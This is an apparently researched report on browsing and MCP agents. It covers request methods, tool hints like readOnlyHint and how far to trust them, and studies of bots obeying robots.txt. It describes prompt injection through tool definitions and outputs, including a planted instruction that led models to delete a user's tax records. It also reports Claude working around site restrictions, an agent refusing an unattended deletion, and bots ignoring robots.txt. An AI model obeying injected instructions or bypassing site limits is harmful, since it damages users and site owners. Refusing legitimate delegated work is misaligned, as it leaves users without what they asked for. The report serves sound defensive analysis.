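The first looks up an order and the second cancels it, although both may be sent as `POST /graphql`. An agent that asked before every POST would interrupt the user for both. Software that parses GraphQL can tell them apart by checking the first word of the body, because the language reserves `mutation` for operations that change something. As with GET, this works only if the site's developers follow the convention.

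JSON-RPC, a format for running a function on another computer, has no such convention. The request body names the function, such as `getOrder` or `cancelOrder`, and developers can choose any name. MCP uses JSON-RPC, and an agent that connects to an MCP server over HTTP sends every tool call by POST. The agent therefore can't tell from the method whether a tool checks an order or cancels it, which is one reason MCP lets servers attach hints such as "read-only".

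### When the method is hidden until the click

A policy based on methods also requires the agent to know the method in advance. Like WebMCP tools, many buttons run a script that determines what to send only after the click. If a button is labelled "Continue", the agent may have no practical way to tell whether clicking it will send a GET, a POST, several requests or none.

A control's appearance doesn't reliably show which request method it uses, despite Sivonen's rule about links and buttons. Commenters on Signal v. Noise pointed out in 2005 that scripts can make a link send a POST, and that the standard "link buttons" in Microsoft's ASP.NET worked this way.

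An agent's developer can get around part of the problem by having the browser pause each outgoing request. The software can then check the method before the request reaches the server and consult the user if necessary. This would cause false alarms, because many pages use POST in the background to record clicks and other behaviour. The user might also see only `POST /api/v2/action`, which is hardly enough to decide on. Some pages also send their actions over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, and the individual messages have no HTTP method.

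### Products that use the method as a default

The request method is easier to use when a service lists it in an OpenAPI file. OpenAI based a policy on this for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. A custom GPT can have "actions" that call an outside service.

OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a property, `x-openai-isConsequential`, that a service's developer can attach to each operation. If it is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the user an "always allow" button. If the developer leaves the property out, ChatGPT treats GET as not consequential and every other method as consequential.

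Microsoft used the same property and nearly the same defaults for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot's declarative agents, according to documentation from November 2025. Copilot normally asks the user before it sends data to a plugin. By default, it offers an "always allow" option for GET operations but not for POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE, though developers can override this.

These defaults are more cautious than a rule that lets every GET through. The user can still see a prompt before the first GET, which helps because even a read can send personal details to an outside service. Developers can also override the default in either direction, for instance by marking a search that uses POST as harmless.

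The override has weaknesses too. A developer who used GET for deletions without considering the consequences probably won't think to set the property, and the default then treats the deletion as a read. Developers also have a reason to limit prompts that might put customers off. Microsoft advises marking any action with side effects as consequential, yet its own example sets the property to false for `POST /reminders`, which creates a reminder. Few users would want to approve every reminder, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to a larger change.

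OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, the product for which it created the property, and files the production notes under "Legacy APIs". OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* states that personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, although existing ones still work. *Configuring actions in GPTs* states that creation ended on 26 October 2026 for affected Enterprise workspaces and that the standard retirement date is 11 December. Workspaces with an approved deferral, and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. The change affects all ChatGPT plans, but the *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gives detailed dates only for Enterprise.

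OpenAI is encouraging creators to move to plugins, but custom actions don't transfer automatically, so a creator who relied on the old defaults has to set up a replacement and check when it asks for approval.

### An illustrative count

A count with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 GET requests and 100 POST requests over some period:

| Method | Changes state | Only reads | Total |
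|---|---|---|---|
| GET | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| POST | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the agent asks before every POST and never before a GET, the user sees 100 prompts, 40 of them needless. The agent asks before 60 of the 70 changes, or about 86%, and makes the other 10 without asking.

In this example, the method is strong evidence of whether a request changes something. Of all 1,100 requests, 70 change something, or about 6%, but the rate is 60% for POSTs and 1% for GETs. Asking before every GET as well would catch the last 10 changes but add 1,000 prompts, and a user who sees that many will probably stop reading them.

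The agent can do better by combining the method with other evidence. Suppose it checks each GET's address and label for words such as "delete" or "add to cart". This check flags eight of the 10 GETs that change something, along with 12 harmless ones, such as a help page about deleting an account. Suppose the agent also examines the body of each POST. It lets through 30 of the 40 POSTs that only read, but also three of the 60 that change something. Together, the two checks reduce the number of prompts from 100 to 87, needless prompts from 40 to 22, and missed changes from 10 to five. With a less accurate check of POST bodies, the agent could easily miss more changes than it did under the simple rule.

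The count gives every change equal weight, although their consequences differ greatly. The 10 missed changes might all be messages marked as read, or they might include a deleted account. Many of the 60 "justified" prompts might concern trivial changes, such as saving a draft. Many state changes have no serious consequences, and the request method is evidence only of whether an action changes state.

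The average can also hide pages where the risk is much higher. If all 10 GETs that change something are among 50 links on one administration page, a random link there has a 20% chance of changing something, compared with 1% overall. An agent that opened all 50 to summarise them would trigger all 10 changes, repeating the accelerator's mistake.

### Using the method as one signal

On a public page where its user isn't signed in, an agent can reasonably send GET requests without asking, because the user usually has little there that could be damaged. When the user is signed in, the agent should also check each link's address and label, and treat a link called "delete" or "cancel booking" like a POST. It should open only the links its task requires. The accelerator did so much damage partly because it followed links no user had chosen.

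Before sending a request that uses POST or another unsafe method, the agent should check what the request does. If it can establish that the request is a search, it can go ahead without asking the user. If it can't tell what the request does, the unsafe method is a reason to stop and investigate, and the agent can ask the user if it still can't tell.

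## Can an agent believe what a website says about its own actions?

Developers know best what their tools do, so accurate hints on MCP and WebMCP tools, such as "read-only", can settle cases that the request method leaves open. If the shop in the `finalizeCart` example had marked its tool as consequential, the agent would have known to ask before calling it. But a careless or dishonest developer can supply a wrong hint, and neither MCP nor WebMCP checks whether hints are accurate.

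### The hints in MCP

MCP gained its hints, which the specification calls annotations, in the revision of 26 March 2025. Each is a true-or-false field that developers may leave out. The Model Context Protocol project's blog lists the defaults and gives an example of what a client might do with each hint:

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if omitted | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
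| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, could it destroy data as well as add it? | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties, such as the open web? | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

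All four MCP hints default to the cautious value. A client that follows these defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` gives it no new information. Only reassuring hints, such as `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`, change its behaviour. A server can therefore use the hints to make such a client less careful, but not more careful. Many clients don't follow the defaults, however, and an explicit warning may still change what they do.

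An action can also be consequential without being "destructive". The MCP project advises developers to set `destructiveHint: false` on operations that only add something. A tool that buys a plane ticket adds an order and deletes nothing, so its developer could honestly use that label. A client that asked the user only before destructive calls could buy a non-refundable ticket without asking.

Each hint describes a whole tool, not a particular call. Suppose a hotel's `manage_booking` tool accepts either "view" or "cancel" as an input. The hotel has to label the tool for its most harmful use, cancelling, so the agent would ask the user for permission even to view a booking. The Model Context Protocol project has an interest group on tool annotations, whose agenda includes whether to add hints that can change between calls.

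### The hints in WebMCP

WebMCP in Chrome has three hints that site developers can attach to tools. In its documentation on Chrome for Developers (2026), Google recommends `readOnlyHint` for tools that don't change state. It recommends `consequentialHint` for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The third, `untrustedContentHint`, marks tools that return third-party material, such as customer reviews, which the agent should examine more carefully.

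`consequentialHint` is closer to what users care about than MCP's `destructiveHint`, because it clearly covers purchases. It also gives new information even to a strict agent, which may already assume that a tool changes state without knowing whether that means adding socks to a cart or paying for them.

The term "read-only" is less precise than it looks. Chromium (2026) defines the hint to mean that the tool "does not modify any state", whereas HTTP requires only that a safe method be "essentially" read-only. Taken literally, Chromium's definition would exclude a search tool that logs each query. Most developers would probably label that tool read-only anyway, and some may also apply the label to tools that make changes a user would notice.

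### The dispute over untrusted hints

The people who designed MCP's hints disagreed about whether the hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

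The specification compromises by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client can weigh a hint based on the information it has about the server.

The MCP project has since suggested asking whether any new hint must be trusted to be useful. A display title is useful even without trust, since a false one can at worst confuse someone, but `readOnlyHint` requires trust because a client should skip a confirmation only if it believes the hint.

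This leaves open which servers count as trusted. The project reports that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinctions. WebMCP has no installation step, so clients can't use installation as a sign of trust there.

Google gives agent developers different advice. In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) told them to assume that a WebMCP tool changes state unless its description or annotations "clearly state otherwise". This default is as cautious as MCP's, but the exception applies equally to the user's bank and to a site the agent found a minute ago, so an unknown site can avoid the extra caution by labelling its tools read-only. In the same guidance, Google warns that sites may hide malicious instructions in their tool definitions. It thus allows an agent to be less cautious because of text that it elsewhere treats as a possible attack.

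Google also lists this advice among its deterministic guardrails, which should work the same way every time. Ordinary code can read a true-or-false field that consistently, but a language model has to judge whether a description is clear, and an attacker can write the description to influence that judgement. The field can also influence the model if the model sees it. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a read-only label could draw models towards a malicious tool, although the effect varied widely between tests.

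Google recommends other protections, such as limiting the agent to sites relevant to its task. But an agent developer can fix the exception directly by applying it only to sites the agent has some independent reason to trust.

### Why warnings need less trust than reassurances

One way to settle the dispute is for an agent to accept warnings from any site but reassurances only from trusted sources. A false warning only causes an unnecessary pause, while a false reassurance can lead to harm.

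In a simple model, let *c* be the inconvenience of pausing to ask the user, *H* the harm of an unwanted action, and *p* the probability that a call will cause that harm. If the user always catches the mistake when asked, asking is worthwhile when *pH* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*H*.

Suppose an unwanted non-refundable booking is 500 times as bad as a pause to ask the user. The agent should then ask whenever the probability of such a booking is above 1/500, or 0.2%, so an estimate of 5% for an unfamiliar tool is more than enough reason to ask. A false reassurance could do up to 500 times as much harm as a false warning, which would only cause an unnecessary pause.

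The same numbers determine how reliable a reassuring label has to be. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 0.2% means odds of 1 to 499. To move the agent from 5% to 0.2%, the label must be about 26 times as common on harmless tools as on harmful ones (499 ÷ 19). If 80% of harmless tools carried it, no more than about 3% of harmful tools could.

An agent that accepts warnings must not treat a missing warning as reassurance. A dishonest shop could mark five trivial tools as consequential and leave a sixth, the payment tool, unmarked, which may make it look safe by comparison. The agent should apply its usual default to the unmarked tool.

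### When a site warns too much

A site may also have a reason to give false warnings. A streaming service loses money when customers leave, so it might mark `cancel_subscription` as consequential and leave `upgrade_plan` unmarked. If agents accept every warning, the service can use them to make cancelling harder.

If the user is present, the obstacle is small, because a user who has just asked to cancel can answer one more question. An agent with a cautious default would also treat the unmarked upgrade as a change of state, so the service gains little by leaving it unmarked.

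A false warning can do much more harm if the user is away. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to delete a note through an MCP server. When Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, ran without anyone present, it refused because nobody could approve the deletion. An agent that similarly refused to cancel a subscription the night before it renewed could cost its user another year's fee. The harm from a false warning is then far greater than a pause, so the asymmetry argument no longer holds in its simple form.

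Malicious sites could also abuse the wording of a warning. The minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) record a discussion of how they could exploit text that the browser displays in its own trusted interface. A streaming service, for example, could make "You will lose everything" look like a message from the browser. Participants also discussed how to keep the site and the agent from both prompting the user. Johann Hofmann of Google said the group should not give websites "leverage points to abuse".

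Because of these problems, an agent should treat a warning only as a reason to check the action, and decide for itself what the check requires. If the user has already said "cancel my subscription tonight, whatever the notice says", the agent can go ahead without asking. If it does need to ask, it should write the question itself and include the relevant facts, such as the date when access ends. If a site marks all its tools as consequential, the agent can't use the warnings to tell them apart, but it can use other evidence.

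### How descriptions can mislead

Some descriptions are honest but vague, like the name `finalizeCart`. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "process local files", which could mean searching, renaming or deleting them.

Other descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns the forecast as promised, but also stores the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may consider these ordinary features, but a user who asks about the weather in a town with a specialist clinic may not want the site to keep a record of the query.

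A label can also be false. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server, zerops-mcp, whose documentation called its GitHub connection read-only, although its code included an undocumented function for changing user information. The documentation for another server, longport-mcp, described access to a financial service but left out functions that submit and cancel trading orders. These mismatches don't show whether the developers meant to deceive anyone, but the agent faces the same risk either way.

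Attackers can also put instructions in the tool's definition. Huang gave the example of a tool whose name begins with `get_weather` and continues with a command to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the user's location. Because the agent reads all the definitions before it chooses a tool, it can receive the command without calling any tool.

Instructions can also arrive in a tool's output, even when the site is honest and its labels are correct. Yao and colleagues tested this with a tool that only listed a user's notes. The user wanted to delete one old draft, but the list ended with a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records too. Four of the five low-cost models carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The listing tool was read-only in the ordinary sense, and the harm came from what the agent did after reading its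 output. `untrustedContentHint` is meant for such cases, but a site that omits it may still return hostile text.

A website can also design a tool to collect more personal data than the task requires. Huang compared `get_dresses(size, price)` with a version that also takes the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status. An agent that knows these details may fill them in to be helpful, and the shop can build a profile of someone who has never signed in. The shop could label both versions read-only, even though the second collects this extra data, because the label only covers what the tool changes.

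Chrome for Developers advises agents to include personal information in a tool's inputs only when the tool strictly requires it. The site decides which inputs the tool's schema marks as required, so an agent can't rely on the schema to determine what is strictly necessary. A better test is whether a person could do the same task on the site without giving the information. If shoppers can browse dresses without saying whether they are pregnant, the agent should leave that input blank, or use the ordinary page if the tool won't run without it.

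### How accurate the labels are

In 2026, several groups tried to measure the labels and descriptions of MCP tools. The results are only indirect evidence about WebMCP, because different developers write its tools. But the results do show what happens when developers label their own work and nobody checks it.

Many developers leave the hints out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines. Of the 195 that started, 194 offered at least one tool; 72 of these had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none. In total, 58.8% of tools had no hints. Because no server had hints on only some of its tools, a missing hint reflects the developer's habits more than it describes the tool.

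Hints are more common on servers that people reach over the internet, but one publisher inflates the total. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools on such servers and found that 74.0% had at least one hint. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the figure falls to 52.8%. The most common set of values in the full collection (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) was this publisher's template, so a completed hint doesn't show that anyone considered the particular tool.

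Only 3.1% of the tools in this collection declared a destructive action. Yao and colleagues judged 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) in a different sample to be destructive, using a broader definition that included sending messages and moving money. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many risky tools carry no warning. Yao and colleagues also estimated that 70% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server.

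The best available test of reassuring labels comes from the same study. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with applications that use MCP, and calculated what would happen if every application asked the user for approval unless the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairs, the tool would still run without approval because its developer had labeled it that way. Including destructive tools that the researchers' detection program had missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

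Under this rule, the applications would also ask about roughly 82% of the harmless tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive, so only about 18% of those tools had a reassuring label. Among the flagged tools, then, a reassuring label was about three times as common on harmless tools as on destructive ones (18 ÷ 5.4). In the booking example, it had to be 26 times as common.

A label that reliable would reduce the agent's estimate from 5% to about 1.6%, which is still eight times the level at which it should ask. The label could make a difference when less is at stake. If the harm were only 50 times as bad as a pause, the agent should ask when its estimate is above 2%, and the label would bring the estimate just below that.

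This calculation is rough. It covers only tools that already looked risky. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the study had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Some of the 5.4% may also be payment or messaging tools whose developers correctly followed MCP's narrower definition. But the average mostly reflects ordinary developers, and an attacker would choose the reassuring label on purpose.

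Two other groups compared descriptions with code. Shi and colleagues used a language model to check 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93%. In most of these, the description overstated what the code could do, which is more likely to make a task fail than to cause a hidden change. Li and colleagues examined 10,240 servers and found that for about 13% of them, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do. They compared the code with files such as the project's README, so an agent might still see an undocumented function in the server's list of tools. Both figures therefore overstate the share of tools that would secretly change something during a read-only task.

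Few applications currently act on the hints. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits, and only Codex CLI combined several hints to decide when to ask the user. It used all of MCP's hints except `idempotentHint`. VS Code normally asks before each call but skips the question for tools marked read-only. Developers therefore have little reason to label their tools carefully, and they may be more tempted to label them falsely if more applications start to rely on the labels.

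### Evidence beyond the site's word

An agent's developer can look for evidence that the site doesn't control, such as an audit in which someone compares the tool's code with its label. This is hard for a website because the code that matters often runs on a server that outsiders can't inspect. Half of the servers in the MCP registry were available only over the internet by August 2026, according to Afsar. Automated audits also make mistakes. Fewer than half of a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners held up when people checked them, according to research by Chen and colleagues that Afsar cites.

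An audit can also go out of date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool is unchanged since someone approved it. The catalogue recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the tool's definition changes. This would reveal a changed description, but not a change to the code behind it. App marketplaces have had the same problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's server code after approval.

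Technical limits can be stronger evidence than an audit because they don't depend on anyone's description. If an agent's login can read orders but not change them, a mislabelled tool that uses only that login can't cancel an order. The MCP project similarly distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces it. When a client needs a guarantee, the project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of the server's users turn on. A browsing agent usually works in the user's full login session, so it can get this protection only where the site offers restricted access.

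A contract can also be a detailed promise. Trofimov and Novikov want tools to declare, for example, how a client can check whether an order went through and what cancelling it would undo. These statements are easier to test than "non-destructive", and a business agreement could penalize the site if they proved false. Without a test or a penalty, an agent still has only the site's word that they are true.

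An agent can also observe what a tool does. It could read the user's cart, call a tool marked read-only, and read the cart again to see whether it changed. In a message to a W3C security list, Jones (2025) called for a separate layer of software to compare a tool's declared intent with its results. This check cannot prevent harm from the first call, but a browser maker could combine results from many users or run the tool on test accounts.

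To meet the 0.2% standard in the booking example, the browser maker would need about 1,500 calls without an unexpected change. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 calls would be only about 5% (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that the calls are independent, the tool stays the same and the observer can see every change. A site could defeat the test by making no unexpected changes until it had a good record.

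*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) proposes that the browser check where each tool came from and attach a trust label to it, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to trust the tool from the tool's own text. This would help if an advertiser's script added a tool to a bank's page and made it look like the bank's own. The agent would still need a reason to trust the bank's descriptions of its own tools, because verifying a tool's origin doesn't show whether its description is correct.

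## How well do bots obey robots.txt, and what does that show?

When a site labels its own tools, the agent has to decide whether to believe the site. With robots.txt, the site has to hope that its visitors will cooperate. The file asks automated visitors to stay out of some or all of a site's pages, but nobody enforces it. Site owners have used it since 1994, so there is a long record of how bots treat voluntary rules. Voluntary rules for browsing agents depend on the same goodwill.

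### What a robots.txt file can express

Martijn Koster, who ran a website, came up with robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed it, according to the slides *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal standard until the IETF published RFC 9309. In that document, Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, define three kinds of line. A hotel might use them like this:

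```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /*?action=
Allow: /account/help

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /rooms/
```

The `User-agent` line gives the name of a bot, or `*` for every bot the file doesn't name. The other lines give patterns that a crawler compares with the start of each address. If several patterns match, the longest one applies, so most bots may read `/account/help` but nothing else under `/account/`. If no pattern matches, the bot may fetch the page. ExampleBot follows only the group with its own name, so it should avoid `/rooms/` but may visit `/account/`, which the hotel's owner might not have intended.

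Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. A June draft of the standard (IETF, 2022) said crawlers "are expected to obey" the rules, but the final version says "requested to honor". Koster and colleagues add that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and tell site owners who need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login. Listing a private address in the file makes it public, because anyone can read the file.

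Robots.txt rules apply to addresses, whatever the request method. If the hotel disallows `/bookings`, the rule covers both viewing a booking and making one, so the owner can't permit only viewing. A WebMCP tool such as `bookSlot` has no address of its own for the owner to list. Newer proposals, such as agent-permissions.json, try to cover actions directly.

It is also unclear whether the robots.txt standard covers browsing agents. RFC 9309 describes crawlers as "automated clients", which would include browsing agents, but its example is a search engine that follows links to build an index.

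### The Duke experiment

The most detailed test of compliance is a Duke University study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, and identifies 130 bots by the names they gave in their requests.

For the main experiment, the university changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. The original file disallowed only two error pages and a secure area. The next version left access unchanged but set a 30-second wait between requests with `Crawl-delay`, a line that many sites use although it isn't part of RFC 9309. The third version restricted most bots to one section, `/page-data/`, and the last barred them from the whole site. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and bingbot.

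Kim and colleagues calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1 for each rule:

- For the crawl delay, the ratio is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds.
- For the single-section rule, it is the share of requests that went to `/page-data/` or to robots.txt, which bots may always read.
- For the full ban, it is the share of requests that went to robots.txt.

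The averages were 0.618 for the crawl delay, 0.314 for the single-section rule and 0.261 for the full ban. Individual bots varied widely:

| Bot | Operator and purpose | Crawl delay | Single section | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetches pages for users | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, collects training data | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, collects training data | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
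| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, builds a search index | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, collects training data | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| HeadlessChrome | Various, unidentified | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

HeadlessChrome is the name Chrome sends to websites when a program runs it without a visible window. Many scrapers use such "headless" browsers and don't identify their operators. Headless browsers had an average compliance score of 0.153 across the three rules, the lowest of any category.

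Nine of 34 bots (26%) never requested robots.txt during the crawl-delay test. In each of the other two tests, 15 of 47 (32%) never did.

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. This is true on average, but OpenAI's two bots fetched many pages outside the permitted section and then obeyed the full ban. During the ban, ChatGPT-User made 1,126 requests, all for robots.txt, so it apparently checked the file about 80 times a day and left each time.

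### What the ratios measure

The averages are weighted by traffic, so a few busy bots can dominate them. If each of the study's nine categories counts equally, the average is 0.672 for the crawl delay, 0.378 for the single-section rule and 0.382 for the full ban. Compliance is still much lower for the access rules than for the crawl delay, but the difference between the two access rules almost disappears. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that bots comply less when a rule closes off pages, but little evidence that they comply less with a full ban than with a partial one.

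The categories can also mislead. The row for "AI assistants" has the same three figures as ChatGPT-User, so it describes one company's bot. Search engine crawlers averaged 0.186 under the full ban, although the five that the study lists individually scored between 0.363 and 1.000. Other crawlers must have lowered the average, and these may include some of the exempt bots, which had permission to fetch the pages.

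Some bots complied by accident. A bot that visits every few minutes satisfies a 30-second delay even if it never reads robots.txt, and the study counts a visitor that made only one request as fully compliant. Slack's image fetcher never read the file during the crawl-delay test but scored 0.98.

To allow for such cases, Kim and colleagues compared each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the original file. ChatGPT-User scored 0.910 for the crawl delay, slightly below its usual rate, so the request to slow down evidently had no effect. Its behaviour under the single-section rule was also no different from usual. ClaudeBot's score of 0.480 for the crawl delay was also about normal, but its scores for both access rules rose sharply, which is much better evidence that it was following the file.

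A bot that breaks the rules can also score above 0 on these ratios. If a bot reads robots.txt once, ignores the ban and fetches one page, it scores 0.5 because half of its requests went to robots.txt, even though it never complied. If it fetched nine pages instead, it would score 0.1. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore easier to interpret than those in between.

The comparison excludes bots that made fewer than five requests under any version of the file, which biases it in the other direction. A bot that checked the file twice in two weeks and stayed away would have obeyed perfectly but been left out.

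Another possible problem is spoofing, in which one bot uses another's name. For bots whose traffic came almost entirely from one network, the researchers treated requests from other networks as suspicious. They found suspicious requests under the names of 18 bots, but usually only a handful for each. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103. Spoofing therefore explains little of the non-compliance in this experiment, though it may be more common elsewhere because the university already filtered out some impostors.

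The study's most serious gap for this report's question is that it can identify only bots that give a recognisable name. Browsing agents often use ordinary browsers. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven agents and found that only one was detected by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The agents differed from people in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, but a server's request log doesn't normally record that. An agent that looks like a person using Chrome therefore won't appear in a table of bots, whether or not it obeys robots.txt.

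### Other tests of the same bots

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They examined 24 names that AI companies use in robots.txt and watched which bots visited test sites. They had enough evidence to judge eight bots. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

This largely agrees with Duke's results for the full ban, except on Applebot. Liu and colleagues recorded it as obedient, but it scored 0.043 at Duke. They also tell us little about the other 16 names. Some of those bots never visited the test sites, and three of the names are settings that site owners can use to control how a company uses their pages, not real crawlers.

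*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, October 2025) reports a more direct test of ChatGPT-User. The researchers set up a web server, allowed the bot to visit everything except one directory, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside that directory. The server's log for 28 March 2025 shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page. At the time, OpenAI's documentation said site owners could use robots.txt to keep this bot out.

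This result differs from Liu and colleagues' finding and from the perfect score at Duke, possibly because Cui and colleagues used a partial ban. ChatGPT-User ignored Duke's partial ban as well. The bot may have checked only whether a site had banned it entirely and ignored narrower rules, which would fit both results. But the log shows only one visit, which isn't enough to establish how the bot usually behaved.

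Cui and colleagues also chose five popular sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Billboard, and asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from them. Depending on the site, it answered 36% to 60% of the questions correctly. On a site that sells security cameras, ChatGPT got 60% right and Perplexity 56%, while assistants from Cohere and You.com got none right. The researchers took the correct answers as evidence that the bots had visited the sites. Correct answers are weaker evidence than a server log, because an assistant could have found the same price on another site or in a search engine's index.

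More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells websites tools for monitoring AI bots and charging them for access, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) reports that about 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the second half of 2025 broke an explicit rule. For ChatGPT-User, the figure was 42%.

TollBit reported that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. The figure covers only one region and one kind of bot, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. Of the European sites that named ChatGPT-User in robots.txt, almost half still had it fetch pages they had disallowed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The shares for Bytespider and Youbot were similar. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the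 bot's operator never promised to follow the file.

A low count of violations can also be misleading because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can't break a rule that a site hasn't set. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data disallowed Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so that bot had fewer opportunities to disobey in Europe.

An agent shouldn't treat a missing rule as permission either, since many owners don't know they could write one. In a survey of 203 professional artists, Liu and colleagues found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Cui and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 582,281 popular sites, and only about 7% named any AI bot.

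### Visits that a user asked for

Much of the disagreement is about user-triggered fetchers, bots that visit a page because a user has just asked for something, rather than to build an index. Their operators have different policies:

| Operator | Bots that crawl automatically | Bots that act on a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot follow robots.txt | For ChatGPT-User, the rules "may not apply" |
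| Google | Common crawlers always follow it | They "generally ignore" it |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot follows it | The rules generally don't apply to Perplexity-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot follow it | Claude-User follows it too |

OpenAI says it makes this exception because users initiate the visits. Until December 2025, its robots.txt commitment also covered ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. TollBit's 42% therefore comes mostly from months when that commitment still applied.

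Google gives the same reason for its user-triggered fetchers. One of them, Google-Agent, is a full browsing agent, since it can "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". Google says its ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when crawling automatically.

Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity's position is close to OpenAI's, and Cui and colleagues also found that the company explicitly exempted Perplexity-User from robots.txt. The researchers disagree about whether Perplexity promised that its other bot, PerplexityBot, would obey the file. Kim and colleagues recorded that it made no such promise, while Liu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues recorded that it did.

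Anthropic states that its three named bots, including Claude-User, honour robots.txt and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. Willison tried Claude-User in May 2025 and found that it "appears to obey robots.txt". Anthropic also hosts browsers that Claude uses to complete tasks, under the name Claude-Agent, but covers them on a separate page. A company's promise for its fetcher may not extend to its browsing agent. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

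The case for the exemption is that an agent working for a user resembles a browser, and browsers don't check robots.txt. If a person is allowed to open a hotel's price list in Chrome, it seems odd to forbid an assistant from opening it for them, especially if they have trouble using the page themselves. The original problem was also the number of requests. A crawler may request every page on a site, while one visit for one user puts little load on the server.

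TollBit accepts that this argument is reasonable but gives an example where it fails. A user asks for the best laptop deal, and the agent visits 50 review sites. The user didn't choose any of those pages and may never hear of most of them. With millions of users, such visits can produce as much traffic as a crawler. Publishers also lose readers when people see only the agent's summary. By TollBit's count, the click-through rate from AI services fell from 0.8% to 0.27% during 2025.

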